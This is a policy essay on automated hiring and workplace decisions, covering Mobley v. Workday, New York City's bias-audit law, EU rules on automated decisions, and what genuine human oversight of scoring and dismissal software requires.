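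Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 30 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about six in a million, so almost certainly every applicant is accepted by at least one employer. If all ten buy one system that makes the same mistakes each time, there are still 3,000 wrongful rejections in total, but they all fall on the same 300 people, who are rejected by every employer.

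Real managers share prejudices, so their errors are not independent and the contrast is smaller in practice. A shared system also has the advantage that one correction can fix the error at all ten firms. But somebody has to notice the error first, and no single employer has much reason to look, because each still receives 700 good applicants, just as it would if the errors were independent.

Creel and Hellman are probably too lenient about the isolated case, since an employer owes even a single applicant some consideration. But they are right that scale makes the wrong far more serious. One of their remedies is to add randomness, so that the same people do not lose every time. The random sample suggested earlier would help. If each of ten employers reads 50 of its 950 rejected applications, chosen independently, an applicant whom the software rejects at all ten has about a 42 per cent chance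 that at least one recruiter will read her application.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a software provider is liable when its product disadvantages job applicants at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that, by his account, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none, sometimes receiving a rejection within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact to continue.

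Workday argued that it was not the employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not recruit candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

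In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim as a group. Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that one of its tools compares applicants' skills with the vacancy and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a tool can play a part in a decision without rejecting people automatically. At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, and the ruling mainly meant that other applicants would be notified of the case.

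Three rulings in 2026 mostly went against Workday. In March, Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees. In June, she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the company can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies for disability. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July, she refused to let Workday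 appeal the age decision immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings establishes that anyone suffered discrimination. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, on a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they alleged were true. Workday calls the claims false. In a statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it rigorously tests its products. Looking only at qualifications would not rule out disparate impact, which can arise when a qualification excludes one group more often and the job does not require it.

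To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must identify a particular practice, show a significant disparity, and show that the practice caused it. Workday attacked all three points in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that:

- two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them;
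- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation;
- for most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.

Workday also pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the feature made no difference, because most applicants will report rejection or silence with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million offers in 2024, or about 13 applications for every offer. Only a comparison of the rates of rejection or silence could reveal a difference between the two groups of employers.

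The strongest-looking fact in Mobley's case, his repeated rejection, is a good reason to investigate but does not prove bias. By the same arithmetic, if each application had a 2 per cent chance of success, about 13 per cent of people who made 100 applications would fail every time.

On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear Workday's request to split up the age claim and the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Workday's argument that recruiters make the decisions also depends on whether recruiters correct biased recommendations, which researchers have tested separately.

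Employers cannot safely leave it to their AI provider to prevent discrimination. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Federal policy has moved the other way, with an executive order that sidelines disparate impact, but the law firm Fisher Phillips still advises employers to analyse their outcomes by age, race and sex (*Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*).

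### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is meant to uncover bias without waiting for a lawsuit. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates (as "impact ratios") by race and sex, but not by age or disability, two of the main grounds in Mobley's case.

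For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

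Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public report and by November 2024 had found 44, covering 116 audits. These included reports for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies. An employer with a poor ratio has a strong incentive to decide that the law does not apply to it, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

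Enforcement was also weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". The department has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

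Full compliance would still have left gaps. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.4 and keep using the tool. For tools that return a score, the rules reproduced in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) base the ratio on how often each group scores above the median. If 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group score above it, the published ratio is 1.0. But if the recruiter sees only the top 50 applicants and 40 of them are men, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.25. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the system and what evidence to collect.

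The law did produce the first public audits of this kind. It also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether without anyone having to enforce it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants benefited only if the recruiters who took over were fairer than the tools. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits, so applicants could do little with the law themselves.

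### Requirements for equal treatment

The provider should validate the score against job performance, using measures that do not depend only on managers' opinions, such as error rates in a payroll office. The validation also has to include people with low scores. To include them, an employer can hide the scores from recruiters for a few months, hire as usual, and compare the scores with people's work a year later. Small firms hire too few people to do this alone. With 100 hires and a correlation of 0.2 between score and performance, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.38, so the score might be nearly worthless. The provider should therefore pool results from similar jobs at several employers, and check that the score predicts performance equally well for each group.

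Before the system goes live, the provider should test it with pairs of applications that differ only in name, college, age or a gap in employment, then shuffle the order of applicants and add irrelevant ones. If swapping the name changes the result for one résumé in ten, an auditor needs about 2,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a net difference of two percentage points. The provider should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt. When it finds an error, it should tell every customer and rescore the affected applicants.

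While the system is in use, the deployer should calculate the ratios between groups' selection rates separately for each job and stage, using the cutoff it actually applies, and report the sample size beside every ratio. This requires data on applicants' age, sex and ethnicity; the plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case lacked data on age. Applicants can give this information voluntarily to a trusted third party that returns only totals. If a ratio is below 0.8, or if a smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the deployer should have to show that the selection requirement is necessary for the job or change it.

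Selection rates will rarely reveal a failure to accommodate disability. Only three of 1,000 applicants might need extra time because of a stammer, too few for a meaningful comparison of selection rates. Before the test begins, the deployer should offer everyone another way to demonstrate the same skill, without asking for a diagnosis. It should hold the vacancy open while it arranges this, and the recruiter should not see who used the alternative. An auditor can check these safeguards by applying under an invented name, asking for an adjustment, and recording how long the answer takes and what the recruiter's screen shows.

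Some jobs require speed. An emergency dispatcher may have to read out an address within seconds, and an employer could reasonably test that. But the employer should test applicants with the equipment and adjustments they would have at work. If a dispatcher can type the address to the ambulance crew, a time limit on speech excludes people who could do the job.

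## Which decisions are consequential, and where they are made

A consequential decision is one that significantly affects a person's job, pay, health or prospects, such as a rejection, a demotion or a dismissal. Whether a human has to be in control depends partly on how grave the effect is and partly on where the decision is made. A manager who clicks "confirm" controls very little if the software's output has already settled the result. Even if nobody in the firm would call it a decision, setting a time limit on a test for dispatcher applicants already settles some of their applications.

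### Three legal tests of gravity

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to solely automated decisions that have legal effects on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Rejecting a job applicant ends no contract, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the second phrase. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, but its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. In the UK, whose data protection law grew out of the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats shortlisting, recommending for interview, rejecting and promoting as significant, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. A Future of Privacy Forum (2022) review of European rulings found that courts and regulators have to look at several aspects of each case in less obvious situations.

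The AI Act relies mainly on its list of high-risk employment uses. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the list if all it does is one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case;
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

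A system that profiles people, for instance by using personal data to evaluate their performance or reliability, can never be exempt, so most software that scores applicants or workers does not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the four conditions narrowly. Software that organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt, but software that sorts material into "useful" and "less useful" is probably not. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption just by requiring a human to check the output. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

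For people who already have a job, the draft covers only decisions that change terms of work without which one side might not have agreed to the contract, such as pay and working time. Refusing a request for leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours counts, but moving a lunch break within a shift does not. An omission, such as failing to promote someone, can also be a decision.

The Platform Work Directive has a narrower test with a stricter consequence. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment". The European Union did not define that phrase, but it is sensible to compare the decision's effect with what a worker would lose in a suspension. The courier in the earlier example could lose €900 during a two-week suspension, and she would lose the same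 amount if the platform kept her account open but sent her no orders for two weeks.

These tests differ because they have different legal consequences. The GDPR forbids the decision unless an exception applies, the AI Act permits it but imposes duties on the provider and deployer, and the directive requires a person to make it.

### Three hard cases

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act's employment list | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) |
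|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduler trims an hour from someone's week | Probably not significant on its own | Covered if it ranks workers by behaviour | Probably not equivalent to suspension |
| A ranking whose second page nobody opens | Probably covers people on the second page | Covered | Probably does not protect applicants |
| A chatbot discourages an application | Unclear whether there is a decision | Probably covered if the employer runs it | Probably does not protect applicants |

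Suppose a shop assistant works 30 hours a week and scheduling software cuts her to 29. She loses about 3 per cent of her pay, which is much less serious than losing her job. But if 30 hours is the minimum for employer-paid health insurance, she loses that too. And if the software makes the same one-hour cut every week, she will be down to 20 hours after ten weeks.

Under the AI Act, whether a scheduler is high-risk depends more on its inputs than on how many hours it cuts. A scheduler that ranks staff by punctuality is high-risk even if nobody loses an hour. One that uses only availability and qualifications is high-risk only if it significantly changes someone's terms of work.

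The ranking is a clearer case. If it lists 200 applicants, 25 to a page, and the recruiter never opens the second page, 175 people have no chance, even though the software has formally excluded nobody. The European Commission would treat the ranking tool as high-risk because a tool qualifies if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by prioritising some applicants.

Article 22 is harder to apply, because a person considered 25 of the applicants and nobody considered the rest. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on multi-stage profiling, identifies this problem as selective automation, where human input looks adequate overall but is missing for some people. It also raises the question of whether an effect must actually occur to count as significant, since applicant 180 might have lost to better candidates anyway. It makes more sense to count the potential effect, because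 the employer would have to read the other 175 applications to know which applicants would have succeeded.

An employer's chatbot may deter people before they apply. A visitor with two years' experience learns from it that successful candidates usually have five, and closes the window. The GDPR may not help her, because she herself decided not to apply. The European Commission's draft on the AI Act treats recruitment as starting when an employer identifies and attracts potential applicants, so a chatbot that assesses visitors probably falls within the Act's list. The draft leaves out tools that candidates use on their own to find suitable vacancies. The same advice can therefore fall under the rules when it comes from the employer's chatbot but not when it comes from the applicant's own. This is reasonable, because an applicant is likely to take the employer's advice as its decision.

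The warning might still be useful if it is true, since it could save her an evening. The employer can test whether it is true by hiding it from one in five visitors, chosen at random, and seeing how those with two years' experience fare when they apply.

### When a score is already the decision

In the leading case on where a decision is made, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only gave them information.

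The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

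The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling means such scoring is unlawful, even if nobody invokes the prohibition, unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

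According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the European Commission has since proposed reforming the GDPR so that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states later left this change out of a draft compromise.

Suppose a model labels 100 job applications "low fit" and recruiters reject 97 of them. By the Court's reasoning, the label is probably already the decision. But SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the bank used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same résumé score can be a decision at one firm and advice at another. The provider may not know how each firm uses the score, so the deployer should log every score with the applicant's outcome.

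A rejection rate of 97 per cent does not prove that the label caused the rejections, since the applications may have been weak. To test this, an auditor can give other recruiters 100 similar applications without the label. If they reject 95, the label made little difference. If they reject 70, it probably led to about 27 more rejections per 100 applications. The Court did not require this comparison, but without it an employer cannot tell whether its recruiters are judging the applications themselves or just following the label.

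Résumé scoring also differs from credit scoring in who is responsible. SCHUFA produces scores on its own account, whereas an HR software company usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection, and before buying the software it should make sure it can explain how the software produces the scores.

Employers often believe that a person decides when the software does. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed fit scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the ICO takes the view that a tool counts as decision support only if a human makes every decision about whether a candidate moves to the next stage, so checking only the last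 stage is not enough.

### What 22 recruiters described

Even a recruiter who reads every application may be using criteria written by software. Surati and colleagues studied this in the interviews mentioned at the start. Between September and December 2025, they contacted 560 people in the United States through LinkedIn, 19 of whom took part, and found three more through acquaintances and referrals. All 22 participants had used generative AI in hiring. The researchers asked them, in interviews of about an hour, to reconstruct how they made their most recent hire, and then coded the transcripts by theme.

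Nearly all of the recruiters felt that they made the decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. But their descriptions of their work gave reason to doubt this. A senior recruiter used an AI agent that screened applicants by itself and approved about 15 per cent of them. She said she could "almost blindly" move those people on to an interview, yet still felt in control because "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". Another recruiter described her screening tool as a filter and saw no need to double-check the applicants it removed.

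Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it builds the framework in which people then decide. One director used it to find patterns among the people his team had interviewed, turn those patterns into an ideal profile, and derive a job description and an interview plan from the profile. Others asked it to summarise part of an interview and copied the summary into the candidate's scorecard.

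The clearest example came from a director who insisted that his firm did not use AI for any "real decisions". His team had adopted an AI-written rubric for rating candidates without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that the seventh item did not belong there, and the team ranked the candidates in the wrong order. This can happen even when interviewers score every candidate conscientiously. Suppose candidate A gets 68 points on the other items and 10 on the seventh, while candidate B gets 72 and 2. A wins by 78 to 74, but would have lost by four points without the seventh item.

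Recruiters did not always choose to work this way. Some had been told by management to use more AI, and others needed help with the many applications that candidates had produced with AI. Several had come to distrust résumés that matched the vacancy too well. One treated bold type as a warning sign, and others relied on gut instinct or "vibe checks". A final decision made by a human can therefore be arbitrary too, partly because AI has altered the information it is based on. AI's influence was not always bad, though. One chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a colleague already knew, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her and her test work proved very good.

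These interviews are good evidence that such practices exist, and that people can say they are in control while describing work they do not check. That contradiction appears within individual accounts, so it doesn't depend on how representative the sample is. But the interviews cannot show how common the practices are, partly because only 3.4 per cent of the people contacted on LinkedIn took part. Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and all were recalling past work that nobody had observed.

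Interviews also can't show how many hiring results AI changed, because a person writing the rubric might have included an equally silly seventh item. To measure that, an employer could randomly assign AI-written and human-written rubrics to similar vacancies and compare which applicants reach the job interview.

Surati and colleagues suggest that laws about automated decisions may not cover this influence, but they leave open whether that is a problem. The AI Act covers some of it. Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but one that generates the qualifications itself is high-risk.

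Many of the recruiters used general chatbots, which the draft also covers. Under the draft, a provider that presents its product as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses. A line in the terms of service excluding them is not enough to avoid this. The European Commission points out that an employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool can take on the provider's duties.

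### Mapping the points of decision

Suppose 1,300 people open an employer's careers chatbot, and one eventually gets the job. The deployer should therefore draw up a decision map that lists every point at which the system removes options or sets criteria, and name a person who controls each point.

| Step | Who drops out | What shapes the result | Control to assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Nobody yet | AI-written rubric | The hiring manager approves each item and gives a reason for it |
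| Chatbot | 300 of 1,300 | A warning about experience | The head of recruitment approves the wording and tests its effect |
| Ranking | 950 of 1,000 | The cutoff | A recruiter sets the cutoff and reads a random sample below it |
| Reading applications | 40 of 50 | The recruiter, using the rubric | The recruiter can challenge the rubric and reopen earlier rejections |
| Interviews | 9 of 10 | The hiring manager, using AI summaries | The hiring manager checks the summaries against the transcripts |

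Of the 1,299 people who do not get the job, 1,250 are out of the running before anyone has considered them. If an employer assigns control only at the final step, that control covers just ten candidates, and even they have already been through interviews based on the rubric.

The map also has to show how the steps combine. Suppose one program counts part-time work at half its length, and a second rejects anyone with less than three years' experience. Each may pass when tested alone, but together they reject a woman who has worked part-time for four years. The European Commission's draft treats components as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts.

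An auditor can check the map by sending invented applicants through a copy of the system and altering the output of one step at a time. If altering a step changes who advances and that step is not on the map, the deployer has missed a decision point. The auditor should also ask the hiring manager to explain a few rubric items. If the manager cannot explain an item, the manager did not control it, even if they signed the form. The deployer should update the map whenever somebody changes a prompt, a model or a cutoff.

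### Does this make everything consequential?

An employer could object that almost anything now counts as a decision, since even the wording of an advertisement or a slow website puts some people off applying. If a scheduler makes 600 changes a week and a manager has to approve each one, the manager will approve them without thinking and have less time for the one dismissal that needs care.

A person can control a rule without approving every result, so the objection, though right about individual approvals, does not undermine the map. Suppose a setting in an advertising tool lowers each of 100,000 people's chance of getting a job by a tenth of a percentage point. About 100 fewer of them would get a job, though nobody could say which 100. Somebody can examine the setting and change it, whereas reviewing individual cases would be useless.

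The deployer needs a threshold for which individual cases go to a person. A person should always decide whether to dismiss, demote or suspend someone or withhold pay for work done, and should control how applicants are rejected by setting the cutoff and reviewing the sample below it. Smaller effects should be counted together. The deployer and workers' representatives might agree that a manager must decide any cut that would bring the software's total cuts to someone's hours or pay above 5 per cent, or that would make the worker lose an entitlement such as health insurance. For the shop assistant on 30 hours, the software could cut the first hour (3.3 per cent) but not the second (6.7 per cent in total).

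The software has to measure the total cut in her hours from a fixed starting point, such as the higher of her contracted hours and her average over the previous year. If it compared each week with the week before, it could take her from 30 hours to 20, one hour a week, without ever reaching the threshold, because even the largest cut in percentage terms, from 21 hours to 20, is only 4.8 per cent.

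Any threshold will leave somebody just below it. A worker who loses 4.9 per cent of her pay may need the money more than a colleague who loses 6 per cent, so she should still be able to ask a person to review her case.

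## What human control requires

Human control exists when a person can understand a decision, change it and answer for it, and does so in practice. Review is nominal when the person approving a system's output lacks the time, information or authority to change it. An employer can name a manager for every point on a decision map and still let the software make the decisions. Human control and nominal review both leave a name and a date in the personnel file, so an auditor has to find out what happened before the person signed.

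A manager who has full power over a case but never opens the file does not control the decision. Control doesn't require a quota of overrides, though, because a reviewer may rightly agree with a good recommendation. Whether constant agreement is suspicious depends on how often the software is wrong. If it wrongly recommends dismissal in 5 per cent of cases, a reviewer who has approved 200 recommendations in a row has probably let through about ten mistakes, and the chance that all 200 were correct is about one in 28,500. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the chance that all 200 were correct is 82 per cent, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from the run of approvals.

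Error rates may be high in practice. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. These figures are self-reported, but even a far lower error rate would give a careful reviewer many decisions to correct.

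### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers classify automated systems by how people can intervene in their decisions. With a human in the loop, a dismissal takes effect only if somebody approves it. With a human on the loop, the software issues the dismissal unless somebody stops it. With the human out of the loop, the software issues it and nobody can intervene, although people may have written the rule and may hear an appeal later.

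The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe what happens to a decision when nobody acts. If the manager is ill on Friday, a dismissal stays in the queue when she is in the loop and goes out when she is on the loop. That is a good reason to keep a human in the loop for dismissals, but it does not show that the human controls them. A manager who has to approve each of 200 recommendations might click through them all before lunch. Another manager might receive ten notices a week that take effect after five days unless she objects. If she reads each file, talks to each worker and stops three of the dismissals, she has far more control than the first manager, even though she is only on the loop.

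The person's role also matters. *Humans in the Loop* distinguishes several, such as giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing a process down, and serving as abstract proof that somebody has addressed the risks. The person needs some power to fill any of these roles except the last.

### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for a system that is fully automated except that people rubber-stamp its decisions. Two of his examples are border guards and drivers of partly self-driving cars, who can in theory overrule the machine. According to the EU's border agency, a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that guards get much longer to assess an algorithm's tip about a passenger. A driver needs around 10 seconds to take back basic control of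 the car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control.

Employers have a legal motive for quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps a machine's decision. Wagner points out that rules on purely automated decisions do not apply once a person has signed off. The Amsterdam ruling in the Uber drivers' case has since narrowed this gap, but the drivers had to sue to obtain that ruling.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person in an automated system, such as the one who signs off on its decisions, may take the blame for its failures despite having had little control over it. That would protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots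 to fly with inconsistent speed readings.

In an HR department, the crumple zone is the manager who takes the blame for a wrongful dismissal she approved in two minutes. The firm can apologise for her mistake, send her on a course and leave the software unchanged, so the next worker loses a job in the same way. Such reviewers may not feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one.

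### Seven conditions and one dismissal

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight by four conditions: access to the relevant knowledge, power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a reviewer who lacks any of these three cannot reliably protect workers and does not deserve blame for failing to do so.

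Suppose a manager at a parcel depot has to decide whether to follow a software recommendation to dismiss a sorter for six unexplained absences from her station in one month. She is the shift's first-aider, and each time she was treating an injured colleague. The sensor at her station recorded only that she left.

**Access.** If the manager's screen shows "6 unexplained absences: dismiss", he cannot spot the mistake. He needs to see the dates and times, and to know that "unexplained" means only that nobody entered a code. Sterz and colleagues stress that reviewers must understand a system's inputs as well as its outputs.

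The person overseeing the software needs the power to change the outcome for the worker. An override button achieves little if the software has already sent payroll an instruction to end the contract, or if it flags the same absences again the next morning. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options".

**Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. A manager who reaches the sorter's case at the end of a ten-hour shift may know what to check and still be too tired to check it. Boredom can also keep reviewers from checking, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving them stimulating work and autonomy.

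**Fitting intentions.** If the manager's bonus depends on the depot's sorting rate, he loses money by keeping a first-aider who often leaves her station. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where the person responsible for preventing unfairness must also invite only the best candidates. An auditor can look for such conflicts in the manager's bonus scheme, even though his intentions can't be observed directly.

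Human control also requires time, independent evidence and protection from reprisal. These overlap with the first four conditions, and Sterz and colleagues count time pressure among the things that weaken knowledge and power. But it makes sense to require them by name because an employer can supply them directly and an auditor can check them.

The simplest requirement is time. Comparing six absences with the first-aid book might take the manager ten minutes, and if he has only two, he will probably approve the dismissal.

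Independent evidence is information that the system neither produced nor used. From the sensor log, the manager can learn only that the sorter left her station six times. He could find out why from the first-aid book or from a colleague with a bandaged hand. The order in which he sees the evidence and the recommendation also matters, because people who have seen a recommendation tend to notice whatever agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could make up their own minds before they see the software's output.

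Protection from reprisal means that managers lose nothing by disagreeing with the software. If the firm ranks managers by how often they overrule it, they will override only the most obvious mistakes. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may leave a bad output alone just to avoid filing the report required after every override. Firms can remedy this by requiring a written reason for approvals as well, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

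### Two hundred cases in eight hours

If software flags 200 cases a day and one manager reviews them all in an eight-hour day without breaks, each case gets 2.4 minutes. At ten minutes a case, the manager could review only 48, and the other 152 would have to wait, go to colleagues or be clicked through without proper review. Reviewing all 200 in a day would take five people at ten minutes a case, or thirteen at half an hour.

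The firm could instead spend one minute on each of 180 minor cases and 15 minutes on each of the 20 most serious, which also adds up to 480 minutes. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that preselect outputs for review in this way. But sorting the cases is then also a decision, since a dismissal wrongly classed as minor gets only one minute of review.

Flagging fewer people is often better. If the software flagged only the 40 strongest cases, existing staff could spend 12 minutes on each. This works for dismissals because workers whom the software does not flag keep their jobs. In hiring, a shorter list has the opposite effect because the employer rejects the applicants left off it.

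### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14, one of the duties postponed to December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable these people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor how it works;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
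- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

All five are abilities, and the article does not require anyone to use them. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and an employer could still give its reviewers 2.4 minutes a case. Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring employers to choose trained overseers and support them. A court might read "support" as including enough time, but neither article mentions time, independent evidence or protection from reprisal.

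Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to make the decision to dismiss someone. It is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border cases. EU legislators could have written an equally definite rule for dismissals.

How strict Article 14 is in practice will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether reviewers press the override button when they should, since a checklist would just confirm that the button exists.

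### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires that a human make decisions to suspend or dismiss workers. Article 10 also requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight, which is the closest any of the three laws comes to a rule about time. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing it.

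The article, though, requires training and protection for the people who oversee automated decisions and evaluate their impact, while the paragraph on suspensions requires only "a human being". Read literally, it would let a platform train and protect a small team of evaluators and leave suspensions to an untrained clerk with 200 cases a day. A court might well refuse to count the clerk's clicks as decisions. National legislators could remove the doubt by requiring the same training, authority and protection for whoever decides on suspensions.

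Most EU member states have not legislated at all. Only four met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in EUobserver's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

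The delay matters because a directive normally creates duties for private companies only through national law. A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet rely on Article 10 against a platform, although the General Data Protection Regulation still restricts solely automated decisions about her. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026, more than three months before the deadline, Dutch regulators used existing law to fine Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

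### California's SB 947

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, objecting that it imposed unfocused notice requirements even on businesses with harmless tools. The veto stood, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. State Senator Jerry McNerney then introduced a revised bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Many published summaries describe drafts that were stricter than the final law.

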